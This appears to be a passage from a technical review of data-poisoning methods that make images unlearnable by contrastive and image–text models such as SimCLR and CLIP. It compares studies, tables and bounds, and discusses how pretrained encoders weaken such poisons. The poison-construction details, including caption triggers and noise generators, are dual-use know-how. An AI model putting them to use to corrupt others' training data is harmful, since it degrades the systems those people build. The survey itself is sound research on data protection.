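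$$\ell(s) = \log\left(1 + 1022\,e^{-2s}\right)$$

The loss is 6.93 at $s = 0$, about 5.93 at $s = 0.5$ and about 4.94 at $s = 1$. Raising the similarity of partners from 0.5 to 1 thus lowers the loss by about 1, whether the encoder matches them by a faint pattern that survives augmentation or by the shape of a cat. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so once the pattern has raised it that far, learning the content can lower the loss only by pushing different images apart.

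In this experiment it could still do that because images of the same class carried identical noise. This may be why class-wise poison harms SimCLR less than sample-wise poison does.

### Shortcuts without an attacker

Earlier research had found that an easy cue can displace content in contrastive training. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets in which they could control the competing cue. In one, each image contained two handwritten digits, the first always 20 pixels wide and the second between 20 and 80. With a temperature of 0.2, a linear probe on SimCLR's features recognised the first digit 98.7% of the time when both were 20 pixels wide, but 20.3% when the second was 80. An untrained network scored 16.5%. With supervised training on the same images, accuracy on the first digit stayed at 99.0%.

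For another dataset, they pasted handwritten digits onto ImageNet photographs, repeating each digit in nine places before augmentation. The more distinct digits they used, the better SimCLR's features identified digits and the worse they identified the photographed objects. Supervised accuracy on the objects hardly changed.

In the most extreme test, each image had extra channels containing a random number in binary. Augmentation did not change these channels, so both views of an image had the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses, other batch sizes and MoCo's memory of past features did not prevent this, and the same problem appeared in preliminary tests with BYOL. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, was much less affected.

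A few bits are enough because the encoder only has to tell an image from the others in its batch. Suppose, with the same 1,022 negatives and temperature, that the encoder gives identical features to images with the same number and features at right angles to images with different numbers. The loss is then about 5.12 with a five-bit number and 4.94 with a ten-bit number. The second value already matches the loss when partners match perfectly and every negative is at right angles. Chen, Luo and Li likewise attribute the effect to saturation of the uniformity term. They found that the batch size must grow exponentially with the number of bits to keep the loss from saturating, so 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images.

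An attacker's task is harder because the poison must stay faint and survive the augmentations, which the random bits bypassed. But the amount of information needed is small.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the loss permits this outcome. They say that an encoder suppresses a feature, such as shape, if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. Their proof assumes that an image's features are independent of each other and uniformly distributed on a sphere, and that the number of negatives is infinite. Under these assumptions, for every feature, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it suppresses the feature or distinguishes its values. Which kind of encoder training produces therefore depends on which features the network learns most easily.

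A lower loss can even accompany worse features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Seven encoders trained on photographs with overlaid digits showed the same trade-off between recognising digits and recognising objects. This helps explain why Contrastive Poisoning can work by minimising the victim's own loss.

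They also found that harder comparisons change what the encoder learns. With a low temperature, which gives more weight to similar negatives, SimCLR learned shape and texture better and colour worse. A related result is that the best encoder suppresses any feature shared by an image, its partner and all its negatives. Class-wise poison partly creates this situation, since negatives from the same class carry the same noise. These same-class negatives probably push the encoder back towards content.

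*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) confirms the effect for SimCLR and MoCo on CIFAR images combined with handwritten digits. Both methods learned the digits well but the CIFAR objects less well, and SimCLR did worse on the objects than MoCo. SimCLR was also more vulnerable in the first poisoning experiments, though not in all the later ones.

### Gaps between clean and poisoned features

Wang and colleagues turned the comparison between clean and poisoned images into two numbers. Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ be the alignment and uniformity losses of an encoder trained on poisoned data, $D$ the clean images and $D'$ their poisoned versions. The alignment gap and uniformity gap are

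$$\mathcal{AG} = \mathcal{A}(D) - \mathcal{A}(D'), \qquad \mathcal{UG} = \mathcal{U}(D) - \mathcal{U}(D')$$

A positive alignment gap means two views of a clean image lie further apart than two views of a poisoned one. Because the squared distance between unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos$, a gap of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of 0.275 in average cosine similarity. A positive uniformity gap means the features of different clean images crowd together more than those of poisoned images.

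They measured both gaps for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 under 16 attacks, using a poisoned probe for the accuracies:

| Attack | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten supervised attacks that largely fail | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.04 to 0.13 | 86.1 to 90.6 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |
| Self-ensemble protection | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3 |
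| Contrastive Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7 |
| TUE | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1 |
| TP, 2023 version | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4 |

Across the 16 attacks, accuracy correlated at −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap. Wang and colleagues explain that a probe trained on poisoned features can learn a boundary that separates the classes in those features, but the boundary does not apply to clean images if their features are very different.

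The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The attacks fall into two clusters, ten that fail and six that work, and any quantity that differs between the clusters will correlate strongly with accuracy. Among the six effective attacks alone, the correlations calculated from the table are only about −0.61 for alignment and −0.17 for uniformity. Self-ensemble protection has less than half the alignment gap of Contrastive Poisoning and less than a third of its uniformity gap, yet it does slightly more damage. Several attacks are also variants of the same method, so they are not independent data points. The gaps can therefore be used to flag a poison that affects SimCLR, but not to rank the effective ones reliably, and the correlations don't establish that the gaps cause the damage.

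A more informative test changes one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues made AUE noise with increasingly strong augmentation and measured the gaps again:

| Augmentation strength | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 64.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 56.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 52.4 |

Both gaps grow at every step as accuracy falls. There are only four points, but they all come from one method, so differences between attack designs cannot produce the trend.

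On poisoned data, SimCLR's test accuracy dropped to an unusable level after a few passes and then slowly recovered. With AUE, the uniformity gap shrank over the same period, while the alignment gap stayed fairly stable. The encoder apparently learns the shortcut first and some image content later, which would fit a loss that still rewards separating different images.

### Patterns in the noise

He, Zha and Katabi plotted the poisoning noise with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. Noise made to poison supervised learning clustered by class, but noise made against SimCLR did not, and a linear classifier could not separate it by class either. The SimCLR noise also had finer and more complicated patterns, which they took as a sign that contrastive learning is harder to poison.

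Wang and colleagues found similar differences without a contrastive loss. AUE noise was finer and more complicated than ordinary error-minimising noise, and AUE and AAP noise was less separable by class than noise from the methods they are based on. Stronger augmentation thus makes supervised noise more like the noise from a contrastive attack.

However, Class-wise Contrastive Poisoning and TUE both harm SimCLR with noise that separates by class, while SimCLR largely resists autoregressive noise, which separates poorly. Poor separability therefore does not make a poison effective against contrastive learning, and separability by class, which is useful against a supervised victim, is optional. Whether the encoder can recognise the noise after augmentation probably matters more.

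### Labels or augmentation

Keeping the labels and changing only the victim's augmentation can test whether supervised poisons fail because of missing labels or strong augmentation. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained supervised networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, first augmenting them with flips and crops, then adding greyscale conversion. The table compares their results with the SimCLR accuracies from Wang and colleagues. All figures are in per cent.

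| Poison | Supervised, flips and crops | Supervised, greyscale added | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.8 | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Linearly separable patterns | 23.9 | 82.8 | 90.6 |
| Neural tangent attack | 30.2 | 70.6 | 86.9 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 23.2 | 69.4 | 88.6 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.6 | 38.4 | 88.8 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 19.1 | 19.4 | 48.4 |
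| Self-ensemble protection | 8.9 | 9.6 | 37.3 |

Error-minimising noise stops working entirely when the victim converts images to greyscale, even though the victim still trains with labels. We therefore do not need the absence of labels to explain why this poison fails against SimCLR. Adversarial poisoning and self-ensemble protection still work after the conversion, and they are the only two poisons in the table that seriously harm SimCLR.

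Autoregressive noise is the main exception. It keeps much of its strength under greyscale but hardly affects SimCLR. This may be because cropping and resizing destroy the exact relations between neighbouring pixels that the noise depends on, though SimCLR's lack of labels could also contribute.

AUE tests the same question from the attacker's side. It keeps the labelled loss and changes only the augmentation, yet it still harms SimCLR, which shows that noise made with labels can mislead a learner that doesn't use them. The noise also remains effective after greyscale conversion, with supervised accuracy at 18.2% in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

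The evidence suggests that augmentation is the main reason error-minimising noise fails, but it does not rule out a role for the loss. The AUE result depends on a poisoned probe, and a clean probe recovers some of the accuracy on AUE but not on Contrastive Poisoning. Optimising a contrastive loss may therefore damage the content of the features, while AUE may do more to separate clean features from poisoned ones. Training the same contrastive victim on the same poison, once with weak augmentation and once with strong, would be a direct test, but the result would be hard to interpret because weak augmentation also ruins contrastive learning on clean images.

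### A bound that links the two losses

Wang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why noise made with a supervised loss affects a contrastive one. An encoder $g$ produces unit-length feature vectors with $n$ dimensions, where $n$ is the number of classes. A linear classifier multiplies these vectors by a full-rank square matrix $W$, whose largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_n$, are the largest and smallest factors by which it can stretch a vector. The supervised loss is the mean squared error between the classifier's output and a target vector $e_y$, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The contrastive loss uses a single negative and no temperature. Both losses use the same augmentation.

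Let $\varepsilon$ be the average supervised loss. The argument has three steps:

1. If $\varepsilon$ is small, most outputs lie close to their targets. By Markov's inequality, the distance is less than $\sqrt{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ with probability at least $1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon}$.
2. Two views of one image have the same target, so their outputs lie close together. Since $W$ cannot shrink any difference by more than a factor of $\sigma_n$, their features must be close too.
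3. Images from different classes have targets $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Since $W$ cannot stretch a difference by more than $\sigma_1$, their features must lie some distance apart.

Positive pairs are therefore similar and most negatives are less similar, which makes the contrastive loss small. The published bound has two slips, since it replaces exponentials of similarities with the similarities themselves and omits a square on $\sigma_n$. Correcting them for a negative from another class gives

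$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} < \log\left(1 + \exp\left(\frac{2n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sigma_n^2} - \frac{\big(1-\sqrt{2n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\big)^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right)\right)$$

The bound still falls as the supervised loss falls, so the conclusion holds qualitatively. For $\sigma_1 = 1$ and a supervised loss of zero, the bound is $\log(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.31. For a negative from the same class, the corresponding limit is higher, at $\log 2$ (about 0.69), because supervised training does not separate images within a class.

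The model leaves out much of what happens in practice. The third step works only if $\varepsilon < 1/(4n^2)$, which is 0.0025 for ten classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 features for ten classes, so most directions in feature space don't affect its classifier's output. Two views could differ widely in those directions while the supervised loss stayed at zero, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the matrix must be square. The proposition also shows only that one network, the attacker's, can satisfy both losses, not that a victim starting from random parameters will find the same solution.

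### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues designed MI-UE to reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, and they argue that every effective poison does the same. If the two sets of features share little information, training on poisoned images should help the encoder little with clean ones. The alignment and uniformity gaps similarly describe how differently an encoder treats clean and poisoned images.

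Each mutual information estimate is an average over projections of the features onto 2,000 random directions. For a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 with clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising noise and 0.497 with MI-UE. Across nine poisons and random noise, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. The correlation falls to about 0.57 without random noise and MI-UE, which are at the two extremes on both measures.

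Deeper networks lost more accuracy and more information. Error-minimising noise reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 39.1% to 32.1% and its information by 0.037, while it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.5% to 24.2% and its information by 0.072. A linear classifier has no learned features, so faint noise can change its input only slightly.

The accompanying theorem bounds the error on clean data, $R_D$, in terms of the error on poisoned data, $R_{D'}$:

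$$R_D \le R_{D'} - 4\,I(Z, Z') + 4\,H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(Z, Z')$$

Here $I(Z, Z')$ is the mutual information between clean features $Z$ and poisoned features $Z'$, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ measures how much the two feature distributions differ. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning adds Gaussian noise to them.

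Lower mutual information raises the right-hand side, but this is an upper limit on the error, so raising it allows more error but does not require it. The limit is also loose. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is therefore compatible with the account but does not prove that losing information ruins the model.

One of Zhu and colleagues' measurements does not fit the account well. Under adversarial training, error-minimising noise reduced the estimated information by 0.073, about as much as under standard training, yet accuracy was 84.6% rather than 24.2%. This may be partly because adversarial training changes the baseline, since random noise alone then lowers the estimate by 0.052. Even so, the loss of information does not predict the loss of accuracy across training methods. The estimates come from supervised victims,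 so they may not indicate how much accuracy contrastive learning would lose.

Liu, Chen and Zhang offer a competing explanation, that poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones, which makes them less able to learn complex features. They measured linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy a network loses under a simple one-step adversarial attack. With half the training data poisoned, this loss was larger for all eight poisons tested, by 9.6 to 25.4 points at the smallest attack size. However, vulnerability to such attacks can have other causes. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the 32.1% accuracy that a linear classifier reaches on error-minimising noise, since a deep network that had merely become linear should not do worse. These experiments also used supervised victim models, so they don't show whether a poisoned contrastive encoder changes in the same way.

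## Tests on image–text training and on pretrained encoders

The poisons described so far were tested on small image encoders trained from scratch. Many large contrastive models learn from images paired with captions, and data collectors often download a trained model rather than train their own. Both practices change what a poison must do to be effective.

### Poisoning an image and its caption together

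CLIP, OpenAI's image–text model, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together with the InfoNCE loss. Each image and its caption form a positive pair, and the other images and captions in the batch serve as negatives. Such models learn from hundreds of millions to billions of image–caption pairs scraped from the web.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, were the first to design availability poisons for image–text training. They could not use poisons such as CUDA, which need a class label for every image. Error-minimising and adversarial noise need only a loss function, so the team generated both using CLIP's loss. They argue that such noise is harder to make effective here than in classification. Thousands of cat pictures share one label, but their captions all differ, so there is no simple link between noise and text for the model to learn.

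Their own method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), creates such a link by adding a few words, called a trigger, to the front of each caption. It solves

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \min_f\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(f;\ I+\delta,\ T \oplus t)$$

where $I$ is the image, $T$ the caption, $\delta$ the noise and $t$ the trigger. The attacker repeats three steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the current images and captions.
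2. Adjust the noise by gradient descent, within 8/255. For this step the attacker shuffles the captions in the batch but leaves each image with its own trigger, so the noise learns to match the trigger and not the rest of the caption.
3. Adjust the trigger, which starts as a repeated "the" or "a". The gradient gives an estimate of how much each possible word would lower the loss, and the attacker tries the best candidates.

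The process stops when the loss drops below 0.01, at which point the model gives the right partner a probability of about 99%. Random guessing among 128 pairs would give a loss of about 4.9.

Liu, Jia and colleagues trained victim models from scratch on Flickr8k, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, which have 6,000, 29,000 and 82,783 training images, with five captions each. They measured Hit@10, the percentage of searches in which the right item appears among the first ten results. On Flickr30k, a model trained on clean data scored 46.5% when searching for an image's caption. With a three-word trigger, the score fell to 3.8%, compared with 9.6% for error-minimising noise alone and 36.7% for adversarial noise.

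The trigger made much less difference on MS-COCO, the largest dataset, where error-minimising noise alone reduced Hit@10 from 65.1% to 1.7%, the same as MEM with a three-word trigger. Adversarial noise barely worked there, leaving Hit@10 at 63.8%, although adversarial poisoning was among the few supervised poisons that harmed SimCLR. Error-minimising noise worked better on larger datasets, which is encouraging for owners who cannot change captions. Liu, Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to captions lying closer together in feature space when there are more of them. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues up to web scale.

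The triggers are also easy to notice. One added "Conde matsu grinding" to the start of an MS-COCO caption. Restricting the trigger search to words that are likely under a language model changed this to "There he saw", but weakened the poison somewhat. The correct caption's median rank in the retrieval results improved from 1,705th to 1,356th, compared with 5th for a clean model.

### Generating the noise from a text description

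MEM needs the original photographs, so an owner without the hardware to run it would have to upload private pictures to an outside service to protect them. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating the noise from the caption.

A frozen CLIP text encoder turns the caption into a vector. A generator network, adapted from one that draws pictures from text, takes this vector and some random numbers and produces noise $\delta_u$ within the usual limit. Training adjusts only the generator's parameters $\theta_G$:

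$$\min_{\theta_G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(\{f_I(I+\delta_u)\},\ \{f_T(T)\}\big)\big]$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's trained image and text encoders. A low loss means the noise pulls an image's features towards the caption's, whatever the image shows. Training the generator requires images, but using it requires only a caption, which stays unchanged.

Ma and colleagues compared T2UE with the earlier methods. The table shows Hit@10 (in per cent) for finding an image's caption, both in their tests and in the original MEM tests. They used a reduced version of the MS-COCO benchmark. A dash means that the MEM study did not include the method.

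| Poison | Flickr8k, MEM study | Flickr8k, T2UE study | Flickr30k, MEM study | Flickr30k, T2UE study | MS-COCO, MEM study | MS-COCO, T2UE study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 17.7 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 65.1 | 33.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.8 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| MEM, three words | 4.1 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 47.6 | 1.7 | 28.5 |
| MEM, five words | 3.8 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 47.1 | 0.8 | 29.2 |
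| T2UE | – | 11.6 | – | 18.2 | – | 7.4 |

The two studies report conflicting results for MEM, which gave almost no protection in the second. One possible reason is that the victim models in the re-test trained on captions without the triggers. MEM's noise would then have had nothing to match, because the shuffling step is designed to stop it from relying on the rest of the caption. Ma and colleagues criticise the triggers as fragile because a collector can paraphrase or delete them. Whatever the cause, the original scores are not a reliable guide to how well MEM works against a collector who edits the text.

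Both studies found that plain error-minimising noise worked well on the larger datasets. It was also stronger than T2UE, whose main advantage is privacy, in five of the six retrieval comparisons that Ma and colleagues report, counting both image-to-text and text-to-image searches.

T2UE also works against supervised learning, reducing a classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.0% to 1.8% on CIFAR-100. This is unsurprising if the description names the class, because the noise then encodes the label.

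These results show that a poison can disrupt contrastive learning from captions when it covers a small dataset and the victim trains only on that dataset. They provide little evidence about models trained on web data, because the MEM experiments ran on a single A100 graphics card and an owner's pictures would make up a tiny part of a web-scale dataset. Zhang and colleagues find that evidence on protective perturbations in general is scarce outside controlled benchmarks.

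### Fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP

One experiment did use a contrastive model trained at web scale. Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's published CLIP weights on PubFig, which has 58,797 photographs of 200 public figures. They gave the people new names, so that CLIP could not have learned the correct names in its original training, and kept one photograph of each person for testing. They made the MEM poison with a CLIP model based on ResNet-50.

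Fine-tuning on clean photographs raised the ResNet-50 model's Hit@10 from 2.6% to 80.7%. Fine-tuning on poisoned photographs raised it to only 6.7%, close to the 5% expected from guessing among 200 people. The larger ResNet-101 model reached 6.0% on poisoned photographs. But the poison had almost no effect on CLIP's vision transformer, ViT-B/32, which reached 93.3%, compared with 94.0% on clean photographs.

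Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that the transformer's architecture and starting weights may be responsible. The architecture can't be the whole reason, because the same poisoning method had worked on a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch, moving the median rank of the correct caption on Flickr30k from 9th to 343rd. Pretraining can't be the whole reason either, since the method also worked on both pretrained ResNets. A collector may therefore get past an owner's protection by trying a second published CLIP model.

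### Why pretrained weights weaken a poison

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) systematically examined the effect of pretraining, using supervised victims. They fine-tuned all the parameters of networks pretrained on ImageNet and compared these networks with ones trained from scratch. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. GUE treats poisoning as a game between owner and collector, and 14A is a noise generator that uses a pretrained CLIP model.

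| Poison | ResNet-18, from scratch | ResNet-18, pretrained | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4 | 61.8 | 13.5 | 57.5 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2 | 74.5 | 25.6 | 85.1 |
| Linearly separable patterns | 13.5 | 54.2 | 15.9 | 65.0 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 | 12.2 | 85.7 |
| GUE | 13.3 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 71.4 |
| 14A | 41.3 | 65.7 | 24.9 | 72.8 |
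| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 14.8 |

On clean images, the pretrained networks reached 84.1% and 86.5% accuracy. TUE, whose noise targets both supervised and contrastive training, therefore lowered a pretrained victim's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Pretrained vision transformers were even more resistant, with more than 90% accuracy on TUE-poisoned CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the features the network has already learned. A network with random parameters can predict the label most easily from the poison. A pretrained network already has features for fur, wheels and wings, and needs little further learning to link them to the labels.

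Several measurements support this explanation. Replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, steadily restored the poisons' effectiveness. Under error-minimising noise, the parameters of a network trained from scratch stayed close to their starting values, but those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean images, and the pretrained network's training and test accuracy rose together. Freezing either of the first two blocks of layers raised test accuracy under several poisons, which suggests that basic features such as edges and textures provide part of the resistance.

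### BAIT, a poison made for pretrained victims

Making the noise with a pretrained network as well hardly helped. ResNet-18 still reached 59.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise made this way, and 82.7% with TUE.

Li and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their method, BAIT, uses one noise pattern $\delta^j$ for each class $j$ and solves

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\ y^j)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\ y^i)\big], \qquad i \ne j$$

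In the constraint, the attacker trains a pretrained network on poisoned images with their true labels, as a collector would. In the objective, the attacker adds one class's pattern to an image of another class, so that the truck pattern, for example, must make the network classify a cat as a truck. A pattern that overrides the content of another class's images should also dominate in images of its own class, so a victim who trains on trucks with the truck pattern learns the pattern. The attacker starts with the classes that the network confuses most easily and ends with the least similar ones.

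BAIT limited the accuracy of four kinds of pretrained network to 14–22% on CIFAR-10 and 21–28% on CIFAR-100. But it depends on protecting nearly all the images. When Li and colleagues left a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images unprotected, accuracy rose to 71.9%, slightly more than the 67.6% from training on the clean tenth alone. Like other class-wise noise, BAIT's patterns may be easy to remove.

The victims started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR or SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers). Li and colleagues do not mention any weights from contrastive training, and CLIP appears only as part of 14A. The explanation requires only good starting features, so it should extend to contrastive encoders, but BAIT remains untested on them.

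### Starting from contrastive weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already tested error-minimising noise on encoders pretrained with contrastive learning, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. One victim model used a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and the other used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo. Both then learned to classify CIFAR-10 from labelled images. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The figures for training from scratch come from the original study of error-minimising noise.

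| How the victim trains | ResNet-18 (SimCLR), clean | ResNet-18 (SimCLR), poisoned | ResNet-50 (MoCo v3), clean | ResNet-50 (MoCo v3), poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without these weights | 94.8 | 19.9 | 94.4 | 18.9 |
| From contrastive weights, updating everything | 95.2 | 68.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| Frozen encoder, training only a linear classifier | 89.7 | 82.2 | 93.0 | 85.2 |

Starting from contrastive weights removed well over half of the damage, and freezing the encoder removed most of the rest. With a frozen encoder, the noise can only change the values of features that the encoder already computes. Noise that pushes a cat image's features further in the "cat" direction lowers the training loss, but the resulting classifier may still classify ordinary cat images correctly.

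This is a more serious problem for owners than the failure of any one poison. A collector who already has a good encoder trained on older data can use protected images just to fit a small classifier, and later poisons cannot affect the encoder. The larger of these two encoders was trained on ImageNet, which is still well below web scale.

### Poisoning the classifier and leaving the encoder intact

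Lu and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could do better by adding poisoned labelled images to a clean set. This attack damages only the linear classifier and leaves the encoder unchanged, so a victim who later obtains clean labels can fit a new classifier on the same features.

Their attacker knows the encoder, the clean data and the training procedure. The attacker first picks classifier parameters $\hat\omega$ that perform badly, then looks for poisoned images that make training settle there. If $\mu$ is the clean set, $\nu$ the added set and $f$ the encoder, the condition is

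$$\nabla_\omega \ell(f(\mu);\hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega \ell(f(\nu);\hat\omega) = 0$$

The two gradients cancel at $\hat\omega$, so they give training no direction in which to improve. For a linear classifier with the usual loss, such a point is also a minimum.

When there was no limit on how the poisoned images looked, adding 3% poisoned images reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 60.2% with the SimCLR encoder and from 93.0% to 53.7% with MoCo v3. But these images were meaningless noise, with pixel values 100 to 290 times larger than normal, and any basic check would remove them. When the poisoned images had to look similar to real pictures, accuracy was 87.2% with SimCLR and 88.6% with MoCo v3.

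A staged version, in which the attacker first computes harmful feature vectors and then searches for realistic images that produce them, worked better. At 3%, it lowered accuracy to 83.4% with SimCLR and 71.5% with MoCo v3. About 12% of the images made for MoCo v3 had abnormally large pixel values, and removing those restored accuracy to 85.8%. Inserting harmful feature vectors directly lowered accuracy to 50–53%, so such vectors evidently exist, but the attacker struggles to find realistic images that produce them.

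### Victims with other training objectives

Two recent studies test a wider range of victim models, but no contrastive ones. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a noise generator on several image-segmentation tasks and tests it on other tasks. Its noise, applied to about 25,000 training images, lowered scene-recognition accuracy from 71.0% to 45.2%. Some of the victim models need no labels, including a diffusion model that learns to generate CIFAR-10 images. That model's FID, a distance between generated and real images, rose from 3.2 to 58.6. Generating images is a different objective from matching views, so this result doesn't show that the noise would harm SimCLR or CLIP.

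Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, protect images and text from being used to fine-tune large vision-language models. Their method, MMGuard, combines image noise with a short text trigger, as MEM does, and steers the model's attention towards both. They report that it degraded nine open models across six datasets. These models learn by predicting the next word of an answer rather than by contrastive learning, but Zhao and colleagues identify the same obstacle as Li and colleagues, which is that a model can fit the protected examples using what it learned in pretraining.

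## How the measured damage depends on the test

Reported accuracies for the same kind of poison and the same kind of victim can differ by tens of percentage points. With adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10, for example, He, Zha and Katabi measured 81.5% for SimCLR, while Wang and colleagues measured 48.4%. Much of this variation comes from which images train the linear probe, how much of the training set is poisoned, and how strong the noise is. A few disagreements remain after accounting for these differences.

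### Clean and poisoned probes

He, Zha and Katabi train the encoder on poisoned versions of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then train the probe on clean versions of the same dataset. Wang and colleagues train both the encoder and the probe on poisoned images. Both groups measure accuracy on clean test images.

Wang and colleagues also trained SimCLR encoders on poisoned CIFAR-10, froze them, and compared a probe fitted on clean images with one fitted on poisoned images. For Contrastive Poisoning and TUE, the choice of probe made little difference. For adversarial poisoning, self-ensemble protection, AUE and AAP, the clean probe restored much of the lost accuracy.

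A small example shows how an encoder can have useful features and still score badly with a poisoned probe. Suppose the encoder describes pictures of cats and trucks with two numbers:

- The first number reflects the content. It averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.5, whether or not the picture is poisoned.
- The second number responds to the poison. It is $+3$ for poisoned cats and $-3$ for poisoned trucks. For clean pictures it varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

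A probe trained on poisoned pictures relies mostly on the second number, which separates the classes better in those pictures. If it gives that number three times the weight of the first, its score for a clean cat averages $+1$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.04$, so the score has the right sign about 63% of the time. A probe trained on clean pictures gives no weight to the second number and is right about 98% of the time. If the encoder had never learned the first number, both probes would do no better than chance.

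The attacks made with a supervised loss resemble the first case, because they leave usable features but cause the classifier to make errors. Contrastive Poisoning is closer to the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that its noise disrupts the encoder itself, so that even clean images do not activate useful features. Its encoders' poor results on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, where the probes were also clean, support this conclusion. TUE uses labels but behaves like Contrastive Poisoning, so the type of damage seems to depend on whether the attacker optimised a contrastive loss.

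Adversarial poisoning could mislead a probe into associating one class's features with another class's label. If poisoned cat images carry truck features, for example, a probe trained on them would associate those features with "cat" and misclassify clean truck images. A probe trained on clean images would learn the correct association from the same encoder.

Results from the two groups show roughly how large the effect is. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, using the targeted version of adversarial poisoning for the poisoned probe:

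| Poison | Victim | Clean probe, He, Zha and Katabi | Poisoned probe, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | SimCLR | 91.3 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial poisoning | SimCLR | 81.5 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial poisoning | MoCo | 80.3 | 53.8 |
| Adversarial poisoning | BYOL | 78.6 | 53.0 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with SimCLR | SimCLR | 44.9 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with MoCo | MoCo | 55.1 | 47.9 |

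The difference is 26 to 33 points for adversarial poisoning and six or seven for Contrastive Poisoning. Each group made its own noise and trained its own victims, so the probe may not account for the whole difference. When the attacker and victim used different contrastive methods, the results for Contrastive Poisoning differed more, by up to 14 points for noise made with SimCLR or MoCo.

The probe can therefore change which attack looks strongest. With poisoned probes, self-ensemble protection and untargeted AAP both left SimCLR with lower accuracy than Contrastive Poisoning did. Contrastive Poisoning is probably stronger than both against a victim with a clean probe. AUE's strongest result, a worst-case accuracy of 7.5% on ImageNet-100, also comes from poisoned probes. The direct comparison covered only SimCLR on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much accuracy a clean probe would recover on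 larger images.

### Which victims have clean images

Wang and colleagues argue that the poisoned probe is the realistic test because a responsible owner protects the data before release, so an unauthorised collector never obtains unprotected images.

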